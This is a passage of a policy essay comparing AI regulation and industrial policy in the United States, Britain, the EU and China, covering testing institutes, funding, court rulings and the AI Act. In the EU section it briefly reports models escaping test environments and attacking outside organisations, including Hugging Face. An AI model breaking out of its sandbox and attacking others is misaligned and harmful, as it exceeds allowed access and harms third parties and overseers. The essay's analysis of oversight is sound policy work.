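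If an expert costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million covers 40 people, with nothing left for computers. The AI Action Plan gave CAISI 17 tasks, according to its parent agency, NIST. IFP estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsors a bill to put CAISI into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million. His bill would authorise $20 million. The House Science Committee backed it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

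| | CAISI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus part of a loan | About $80 million, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 |
| Staff | No permanent director; recent departures | More than 100 technical staff |
| Testing | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Weaknesses found in every system tested in its first two years |
| Access to unreleased models | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |
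| Power to stop a release | None | None |

More money has not secured the British institute's access to new models. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that British testers regained access after 17 days. The institute had found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but it had no legal means of countering a foreign government's request to foreign companies.

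In November, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to inspect models, require incident reports or halt a deployment. The committee also points out that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could still make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, though a developer might then release its best models there late or not at all. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), had told the committee's chair only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

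CAISI's mandate also limits its work. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes unclassified evaluations that focus on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. It doesn't list loss of control, although CAISI has published advice on handling incidents while a developer trains or tests a model. Staff may be able to work on loss of control, but they have no clear government instruction to do so.

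### Does industrial policy build the missing capacity?

The office that ran the CHIPS Act grants is the best evidence that a government can find the specialists it needs to write and enforce AI rules when it makes hiring them a priority. In 2022 the Commerce Department had hardly anyone who could judge the finances of a chip factory. Congress gave it money for staff, and the department bypassed some of its slow hiring procedures. Within a year of the Act, the office had more than 140 people, including investors and semiconductor engineers.

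It can also lose them quickly. In early 2025 the Trump administration's staff cuts and buyouts removed about two fifths of the office.

The office's skills would only partly suit a safety regulator. Its staff had to work out whether a company could build a factory on time and how small a grant it would accept. They also checked progress before releasing money, which is a kind of inspection. But in a negotiation both sides want a deal, and the company has good reason to explain its plans. A safety inspector has to find what the company has missed or would prefer to hide, and may then have to tell it to stop.

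Pay is harder to fix. Winter and Bullock (2026) point out in *Radical Optionality* that most federal specialists can't earn much more than $200,000, while private packages can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. The British institute also pays less than industry but has still recruited well. Successive British governments made hiring researchers from frontier labs a measure of its performance, and its staff get to study models that few outsiders see. CAISI has offered candidates much less stability. In April 2026 it hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. Higher pay would help, but it wouldn't reassure a scientist who expected to lose the job within months.

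Britain has announced funding for AI safety testing and industrial policy together. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) included an extra £120 million for the institute and £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. Ministers have an economic reason to support testing, because Britain hopes to sell it. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the country's AI assurance industry, which checks other companies' systems, already adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy.

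The same package shows how a government can become more dependent on the companies it may need to regulate. A new £100 million biosecurity laboratory, separate from the institute, will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The credits may be very useful, but a minister who proposed a law that both companies disliked would know that they were supplying one of the government's flagship projects.

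US funding has gone mostly to keeping technology from rivals. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. That is more than twice the bureau's 2025 budget and about 41 times what CAISI gets. Members of Congress put NIST's latest appropriation at $1.85 billion in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. CAISI's share of that is about half of one percent.

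National computing programmes have a similar gap between what the state buys and what a regulator can use. The National AI Research Resource gives American researchers shared computing power, and a recent funding bill provided $30 million for it, according to ARI. At $30,000 a chip, that would buy 1,000 chips, compared with 29,000 in the earlier frontier training example. Testing a model takes far less computation than training one, so 1,000 chips would be a real help to CAISI. But the resource serves academic research, and Jamison (2026), in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*, reports that UC San Diego and UT Austin will run its new operations centre.

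Britain has gone further by letting its institute use Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. Machines like this are most useful for studying open models, which the institute can download and run as often as it likes. They help much less with closed models, which normally run on the developer's computers.

### Why independence matters and how the courts have changed it

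Government tests are more credible when the testers are independent. Suppose a tester finds that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and the developer is a large donor, a military supplier or a company in which the state owns shares. If the tester's superiors can suppress the finding, developers have less reason to fear it, and the public has less reason to believe the next test that finds no danger. Independence also makes rules more predictable, since a company can plan around a standard that stays in place after an election.

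The White House has become more involved in managing CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) repeats a report that in the spring Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the agency. By October the administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to them.

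Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring it prominence and money, and Kratsios told Congress in July that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop. But Cairncross reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on advanced models. It had begun publishing again by early December, when NIST listed a new draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, and an item on a Chinese model, GLM-5.3. A report on a Chinese model is a poor test of the centre's independence, because an American administration has little reason to suppress criticism of one.

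CAISI's mandate also combines testing with promoting American technology. It is supposed to guard that technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and secure American dominance of international standards. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same combination of duties, with bad results.

Congress's standard way to protect a regulator was to create a commission whose members served fixed terms and whom the president could dismiss only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court had allowed this since *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, but on 29 June 2026 it overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority held that an agency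 exercises executive power when it makes rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them in federal court, and that the president must be able to dismiss whoever exercises that power.

A commission that licensed frontier models would almost certainly do at least one of these things. On the same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their job protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", but a new AI regulator would have no such tradition. The FTC ruling also casts doubt on Senator Sanders's plan for a public AI fund, because the fund's commissioners could lose their job protection if a court decides that voting the shares is an executive power. The president could also now dismiss FTC commissioners for accusing an AI company of lying about a safety audit.

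Congress can still limit a president's influence over an agency in some ways. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of the agency's members to be present, or a majority large enough that someone from the minority party has to agree. It warns that such procedures could slow an agency or stop it from acting. That would be dangerous if a model had to come off the market within days. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the larger majority to clear a risky model but only a smaller one to suspend it.

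The other change is that judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. Under a 1984 Supreme Court decision, *Chevron*, they had to accept an agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Court ended that rule in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

Suppose Congress required a licence for any "new frontier model", and the agency applied this to a modified version of a licensed one. Before the Supreme Court's 2024 Loper Bright decision, the agency would probably have won if the wording was unclear. Now a developer can ask a judge to read "new" more narrowly. Congress can still expressly authorise the agency to define a term, and courts still give weight to the agency's factual findings, such as a test result showing that a model can write working malware. But if Congress wants flexible AI rules, it has to say so clearly in the statute, and bills often get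 enough votes only because their wording is vague.

A regulator under the president can still be powerful, as Anthropic found in June, but its decisions may not outlast that president. Britain's AI Security Institute also lacks legal independence because it is a directorate of a government department. But Parliament can pass a law protecting a regulator's leaders from dismissal, and no British court can strike it down.

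### Build capacity now and regulate later?

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, legal scholars at the Institute for Law & AI, think governments should prepare to regulate before they decide how. They call this strategy radical optionality. They assume that AI could transform the world within ten years, that nobody knows what form its benefits and dangers will take, that such a technology will need some government oversight, and that building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

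They therefore conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on preparedness. They want requirements to report and publish information about frontier models, protection for whistleblowers, more government testing, better security for model weights, and a reserve of private-sector experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. They oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws because Congress might remove the existing rules without replacing them.

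This proposal does not entirely put off regulation, because a duty to report dangerous test results is already a binding safety rule if it carries a penalty. Winter and Bullock argue that the rule would be very light, and say that Biden's proposed version amounted to about five companies each sending an e-mail every few months. The e-mails would have relied on some expensive tests, but the companies were mostly running those tests anyway.

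Winter and Bullock also want agencies, rather than legislators, to define which models a rule covers. Their example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock say this would have made the cutoff more or less obsolete. That is an overstatement, since the largest new models still cost much more than $100 million, but an agency could have lowered the cutoff without a new law.

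Funding is the least controversial part. They argue that, given the stakes, even a policy with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing would be worth paying for. This reasoning could justify almost any programme, but the sums here are small. Obernolte's $100 million for CAISI is less than an eighth of the cost of the chips for the training run in the earlier example.

A more serious objection is that delay helps the companies that are already ahead. While the government prepares, they gain customers, computing power and political allies in Washington, and by the time it is ready they may be influential enough to write the rules themselves. Early rules can also help these companies, because large developers can afford compliance costs that would ruin a start-up. Winter and Bullock's reporting duties would largely avoid this problem by applying to only a handful of developers, but they would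 do little to limit those developers' growing political influence in the meantime.

Governments may also act too late. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, worries most about "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions", as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports. Her institute found in tests that recent open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability in January, anyone might be able to download a model with a similar ability by August.

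Winter and Bullock's partial answer is to pass conditional rules before the danger appears. A law could bar developers from releasing any model that, in a government test, gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. But developers would fight that law now, much as they would fight an ordinary one, so the strategy would lose some of the political ease that Winter and Bullock count in its favour. It would also depend on an agency with enough staff to run the test well.

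Events since the essay was published in April 2026 mostly support its diagnosis. It warned that an unprepared government might regulate in a "hamfisted" way, and the export controls on Fable two months later fit that description. Better testers alone wouldn't have prevented that, because officials also lacked a suitable law. CAISI's budget was still $10 million a year in November, so a cheap policy with few open opponents can also fail to happen.

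### Government testers or private auditors?

Private auditors could do some of the work sooner because they can pay market salaries and hire without civil-service rules. But under the White House Accord, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor that finds too many problems may lose the client.

Private auditing doesn't remove the need for a competent government office either. Winter and Bullock examine the two best-known proposals for private AI governance, one by Dean Ball and the other by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, and find that both need such an office to license the private bodies or revoke their licences. The office would need fewer testers than if it examined every model itself, but they would have to be good enough to recognise a bad audit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a British version in which the AI Security Institute would help set the requirements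 for auditors and the national accreditation service would certify those that met them.

A proposal from October 2026 would put a third party between the developer and the government. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director both sets the hacking standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch a mistake. She wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the models. Universities and non-profits run these centres, which don't depend on developers' money because they have federal funding and their agreements restrict outside work. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

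Liu's proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme through which federal agencies approve cloud services after an outside assessor has checked their security. In FedRAMP the cloud company usually pays the assessor, so Liu's version would be better protected against pressure from industry. It would be less protected against pressure from the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. A centre that depends on defence contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark was wrong.

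The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre of the same type for the Commerce Department. The centre could compete with industry for staff, which CAISI struggles to do, and would be outside the NSA's chain of command. But it would be expected to support American competitiveness, so it could take on CAISI's mixed duties along with its work.

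Liu's other proposal, which would cost very little, is for NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does. A company that maintains hospital software could then see whether it qualified, and a rejected applicant could ask why a similar company had been accepted.

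## Has the European Union kept its AI rules while chasing competitiveness?

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers that American and British testers lack. The Commission can demand information from a frontier developer, test its models, fine it and make it withdraw a model. The EU passed the Act in 2024, before it seriously turned to industrial policy for AI, so the EU is the best example of a regulatory state that changed course after legislating. It has since delayed many of the Act's rules on how businesses use AI, but has left the duties on frontier developers almost unchanged.

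### What frontier developers must do

The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, regulated uses of AI, such as hiring. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models. The chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The cluster of 29,000 chips in the earlier example would pass that threshold in ten days. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is not dangerous despite its size. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so it could apply these duties to one that was cheap to train but has unusual abilities.

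Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules), and protect the model and its hardware against intruders.

The details are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Signatories must examine four dangers in particular, namely hacking, large-scale manipulation, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The American order of June 2026 covers only hacking. Before releasing a model, signatories must normally send the AI Office a report on its risks. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

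A developer doesn't need a license or other approval from the Commission to release a model, and under the code it sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can object to those criteria, but it has to find the problem and act.

The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Even for signatories, a model gets a legal presumption of compliance only if it meets an official European standard, and the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated briefing.

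The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, 500 times the cap for a repeat violation of New York's RAISE Act.

### How the AI Office has used its powers

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. By then it had an obvious case to investigate, because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

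It's unclear how well incident reporting worked. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Both accounts could be true if the notice arrived after the post.

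The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The lawyer Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv reports that officials wanted to know how companies prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second request followed by a fine.

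In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that developers should "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

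The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Officially, it has only asked the companies questions and is assessing their answers. It has not announced a fine or an order to change or withdraw a model.

The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the breaches. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The Commission could therefore argue that a company that ran a capable agent in a leaky test environment had failed to assess an obvious risk. That argument seems stronger for a model the company already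 sells than for one it has never released.

The dispute matters well beyond these two cases because American reviews don't cover a company's internal use of its models. If the Commission wins, Europe will have a binding rule for internal use, but if it loses, developers may have no obligations to the AI Office until they launch a model.

Staffing may limit the office more than the law does. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about a third as many as the technical staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. The office would at least have time under draft rules that restart the five-year limit for imposing a fine at each of six investigative steps, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

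### From Draghi to the gigafactories

The political mood changed almost as soon as the Act became law. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, delivered *The future of European competitiveness* to the Commission. He estimated that Europe needed €750–800 billion more investment a year. He also complained that the EU had around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He cited the AI Act's computing threshold, which some leading models had already passed, as an example of excessive caution.

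Draghi's counts are weak evidence that regulation was holding European AI back. The 270 regulators average ten for each of the 27 member states, and many of them deal with matters such as telecoms. He also blamed expensive energy, a fragmented market and a lack of venture capital, and a weaker AI Act would not address any of these.

The EU then turned to public investment. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, and the AI Continent Action Plan followed in April. The Commission expected €150 billion of the total to come from companies and investors. Another part of the plan, €20 billion of public and private funds, was meant for up to five "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The firmest figure was the €10 billion for "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access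 to public supercomputers.

The five gigafactories together would cost roughly a quarter as much as the data centre planned at Paducah, Kentucky. But one gigafactory, running at 40 percent of full speed, could train a model past the 10²⁵ threshold in about three days. The EU is therefore helping to pay for machines whose users may fall under its own rules for frontier models.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

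In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, called for a two-year delay to both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission said there would be no pause, but four months later it proposed delaying only the high-risk rules.

That proposal was the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission published on 19 November 2025 alongside changes to privacy and data law. Negotiators missed their April 2026 target because they disagreed about AI in regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June, and the Council did so later that month. It became law on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk rules had been due to apply.

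| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | None | December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models, including frontier models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Unchanged |
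| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Besides postponing rules, the Omnibus moved machinery such as industrial robots towards rules under its own product law, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. But *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, points out that the Omnibus rolled back nothing already in force. The frontier duties, which had been in force for almost a year, therefore stayed in place. The Commission's proposal would even have widened the AI Office's remit by letting it supervise many AI products built on their makers' own general-purpose models.

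Most of the delayed rules protect individuals from unfair or faulty decisions, so the delay should have little effect on catastrophic risk. The main exception is the rules for AI that controls critical infrastructure. A power grid run by poorly tested software is an easier target for an attacker, or for a model that has escaped its developer's control.

### Did competitiveness hollow out the Act?

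Those who think the EU has weakened its AI rules can point to more than the Omnibus. In February 2025, the same week that von der Leyen announced InvestAI, the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. This arguably reduced the pressure on frontier developers more than anything in the Omnibus, since the threat of lawsuits doesn't depend on a busy AI Office. The Commission also reversed its position on delays four months after firmly ruling them out.

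But critics of regulation aren't satisfied either. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". So far, the EU has not hollowed out the text of the law, at least for frontier models. Supporters of deregulation also had a narrower target than their rhetoric suggested. In September 2025, Draghi wanted to pause the high-risk stage but said that the code of practice had clarified what model developers had to do.

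Another explanation is that the frontier duties survived because few European companies have to bear them. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the 10²⁵ threshold, and most of their developers were American or Chinese, with Mistral the main European exception. High-risk rules, by contrast, would affect thousands of manufacturers, banks and employers. A government gives up little national income by regulating foreign companies, and France's change of mind in 2023, once it had Mistral to protect, fits this explanation well.

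Political pressure alone can't explain why the EU delayed its high-risk rules but kept its duties on frontier developers. American companies have a powerful advocate in the Trump administration, which has attacked Europe's digital rules and threatened tariffs over them, yet those duties remain. The high-risk rules also lacked the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. Officials gave this as a reason for the delay, but it is only part of the explanation, because frontier developers have no official standards either. The Commission gave them a code of practice instead, which a handful of rich companies could help write far more easily than thousands of businesses in dozens of industries could.

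Parliament had voted before OpenAI disclosed the first of the summer's hacking incidents, so the incidents can't explain why the duties survived, though they probably made the duties harder to remove afterwards. By September, von der Leyen was calling for frontier AI development to be paced (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

The small number of European developers seems the most important reason, which is worrying for the future. If the gigafactories succeed, Europe will have more companies like Mistral, and more governments with a reason to protect them. The Commission could help these companies without another Omnibus. It could enforce the rules gently, or raise the computing threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object. Both companies in the planned investigations are American, so the investigations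 will not show whether the Commission would discipline a European champion.

Britain turned to competitiveness before it had legislated. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the promise in that July's King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation. Ministers then delayed the bill, reportedly because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and were in a dispute over AI and copyright. Britain still has no such law. Companies that disliked the EU's frontier duties had to persuade the Commission, Parliament and most member states to change a law already in force, while those in Britain only needed ministers to keep delaying.

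## Do state-led economies regulate AI more strictly?

Governments that direct their economies don't always regulate AI strictly. China, South Korea and Japan were all steering their industries decades before anyone proposed an AI law, but only China has strict AI rules, and those mostly cover chatbot output. South Korea has a safety duty for the most powerful models, but the fines are too small to matter much to a large developer. Japan's AI law has no fines.

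In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (1982), the political scientist Chalmers Johnson called postwar Japan a developmental state, meaning one that puts economic growth first and intervenes directly to build up chosen industries. He contrasted it with regulatory states such as the United States. Park Chung-hee, who ruled South Korea from 1961 to 1979, copied much of the Japanese system. The term fits China less well, because the Communist Party and state-owned companies play a much larger part in its economy, but it is building up AI. Its planning agency cites an estimate of 4 trillion yuan (more than $500 billion) of direct investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, according to *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報.

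### What a Chinese company must do before release

China regulates AI through a series of narrow rules, most of them written by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. Since March 2022, companies have had to file details of any recommendation algorithm that could influence public opinion. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023. That August, the Interim Measures on generative AI extended the filing duty to services such as chatbots and required a security assessment of those that could sway public opinion. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) called China the only country that required a licence to launch such services.

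In China, a company planning a public chatbot has to test it against a technical standard from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The version published in February 2024 lists 31 risks, including attacks on socialist values, discrimination and copyright infringement. Reviewers check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and 96 percent must be acceptable. They also ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted questions, a limit meant to stop companies from blocking every sensitive topic.

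The company sends the results to the CAC's local office, and officials can test the model before they approve it. The first 11 companies received approval two weeks after the measures took effect. By January 2024 about 40 of China's 238 large models had approval, and by the end of that year the CAC had registered 302 services. Zhang found that the process had not seriously delayed the major companies, and lawyers told her that it had become easier since late 2023. Officials were harder on smaller companies that ignored the rules, and in the summer of 2023 Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on their orders.

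Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in hidden data within the file, and online platforms must check for the hidden label.

China amended its Cybersecurity Law the following month and added an article on AI. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing group Concordia AI, explains that the article commits the state to supporting AI research and improving its monitoring of risks, but puts no new duties on companies. The amendment did raise the top fine for failing to remove banned content to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

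### Banned content and dangerous abilities

The pass marks suggest that the Chinese system is meant mainly to control information. A model can answer 100 of the 1,000 test questions unacceptably and still pass. That failure rate may be tolerable for rude or politically awkward answers, but it would be absurd for instructions on making a nerve agent. Zhang notes that the security assessments leave out most aspects of safety other than information control, and that some leading Chinese models of the time had never been rigorously tested for dangerous abilities.

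The measures also have gaps where frontier risk is greatest. They exempt research, internal use and products sold only to businesses, so a developer could run a dangerous model inside the company without filing anything. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but publishing a model's weights probably does not count as such a service, and Chinese companies publish many of the world's best open models.

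The Chinese state also influences technology companies through ownership. One contributor to a forum held by DigiChina (2023), a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, writes that state bodies have taken "golden shares" in private internet companies, which can come with board seats and a say over content. Officials first discussed such shares in 2015 as a way to reduce state control, because the government could then sell its majority stakes. China has more state control over AI than any other country in this comparison and plenty of binding law, but few binding safety rules.

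The system would be fairly easy to adapt. Officials already see models before release and can refuse to clear them. They could add a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons by revising a technical standard, without waiting for a new law. There are some signs of interest. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, chairs a new group on AI safety standards and called for anticipating frontier risks at its first meeting, in March 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), issued under the CAC's guidance in September, warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development might escape human control.

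But the framework is guidance without penalties. It calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority", and its stated purpose is to build consensus. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. AI Safety in China describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Officials began work on a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026, but *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) among the concerns behind it.

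Voluntary promises haven't filled the gap. Seventeen Chinese companies have made safety commitments through an industry alliance, according to China Daily. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that DeepSeek had not joined the latest round, and that no Chinese company had kept the promises it made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. It added that companies elsewhere also had a patchy record.

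China still has no general AI law. The State Council put one on its legislative plan in 2023. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 an official of the planning agency promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation. The agency also oversees much of the state's investment in AI, so it may well prefer a law that doesn't slow AI companies down.

Courts may impose some discipline in the meantime. Under a recent opinion from the Supreme People's Court, a company is liable for harm caused by generative AI software only if it was at fault, but according to the official commentary, developers must take more care as their systems become more autonomous. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2*, adds that the court is stricter about robots. This could give Chinese developers a financial reason to worry about what their agents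 do, though a court can only act once someone has been harmed.

### Does China swing between leniency and crackdown?

Zhang thinks China's lenient treatment of AI companies is one phase of a cycle. While leaders want an industry to grow, regulators mostly leave it alone. Power is concentrated at the top, but Zhang argues in *Agility Over Stability* (2021) that the leaders chronically lack information, so problems can become serious before they react. When they do, every agency hurries to show its loyalty, and enforcement becomes very harsh. This frightens investors and hurts growth, so the leaders tell regulators to ease off.

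Her main example is the campaign against internet companies. On 2 November 2020, financial regulators published strict draft rules for online lending. The next day, Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, had to suspend what would have been the largest share offering in history. Draft antitrust rules followed about a week later, and regulators responsible for data security, education and other areas soon joined in. Big Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value. By 2023, with the economy weak and youth unemployment above 20 percent, the government was trying to win investors back.

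The generative AI measures date from this third phase. In April 2023 the CAC, acting alone, published a draft that would have required companies to ensure that everything their models generated was true. If a model produced banned content, the company would have had three months to retrain it. Seven bodies, including the planning agency and the industry and science ministries, issued the final version in July. It required only "appropriate measures", dropped the three-month deadline and added the exemption for products not offered to the public. Zhang sees this as a victory for the officials who wanted growth.

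She also gives a more permanent reason for leniency, which is that the Chinese state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little desire to restrain them. American chip controls strengthen this reluctance by making Chinese leaders more anxious about falling behind. If she is right, industrial policy has made China's AI rules weaker than they would otherwise be.

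Later rules fit her account only in part. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) compares the draft rules on AI companions with the final version, which took effect in July 2026. The final version covers fewer products and no longer requires a human to take over the conversation when a user seems suicidal. But its protections for children are stricter than the draft's, which a concern for growth can't explain.

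In *The Great Rectification* (2023), Rogier Creemers of Leiden University argues that the campaign of 2020–22 pursued six policy goals, including control of financial risk, and adapted the industry to the government's new economic plans. He rejects the view that it was a temporary crackdown. Officials had started drafting the personal data law in 2018, and a State Council document had set out many of the other measures in 2019. The campaign barely touched robotics or semiconductors, and venture capital investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021. The China Story's *The Dreary and the Dramatic* makes the same case and adds that the competition regulator had hired scores of enforcement staff, which suggests that the government did not expect to return to its earlier approach.

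Creemers seems right about the laws, which are still in force, and Zhang seems right about how hard officials enforce them. Zhang's account implies that a serious AI accident would set off a sudden and probably clumsy wave of restrictions, but China has not yet had a crackdown on AI developers, so this is untested. Creemers's account implies instead that anyone who reads the government's plans should be able to predict the next AI rules, and that the warnings in TC260's framework deserve more attention than their lack of legal force suggests.

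Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) proposes a version of the cycle with two causes, economic growth and the leaders' confidence in Chinese technology. The two usually rose and fell together, but after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, confidence recovered while the economy stayed weak, so this version no longer gives a clear forecast.

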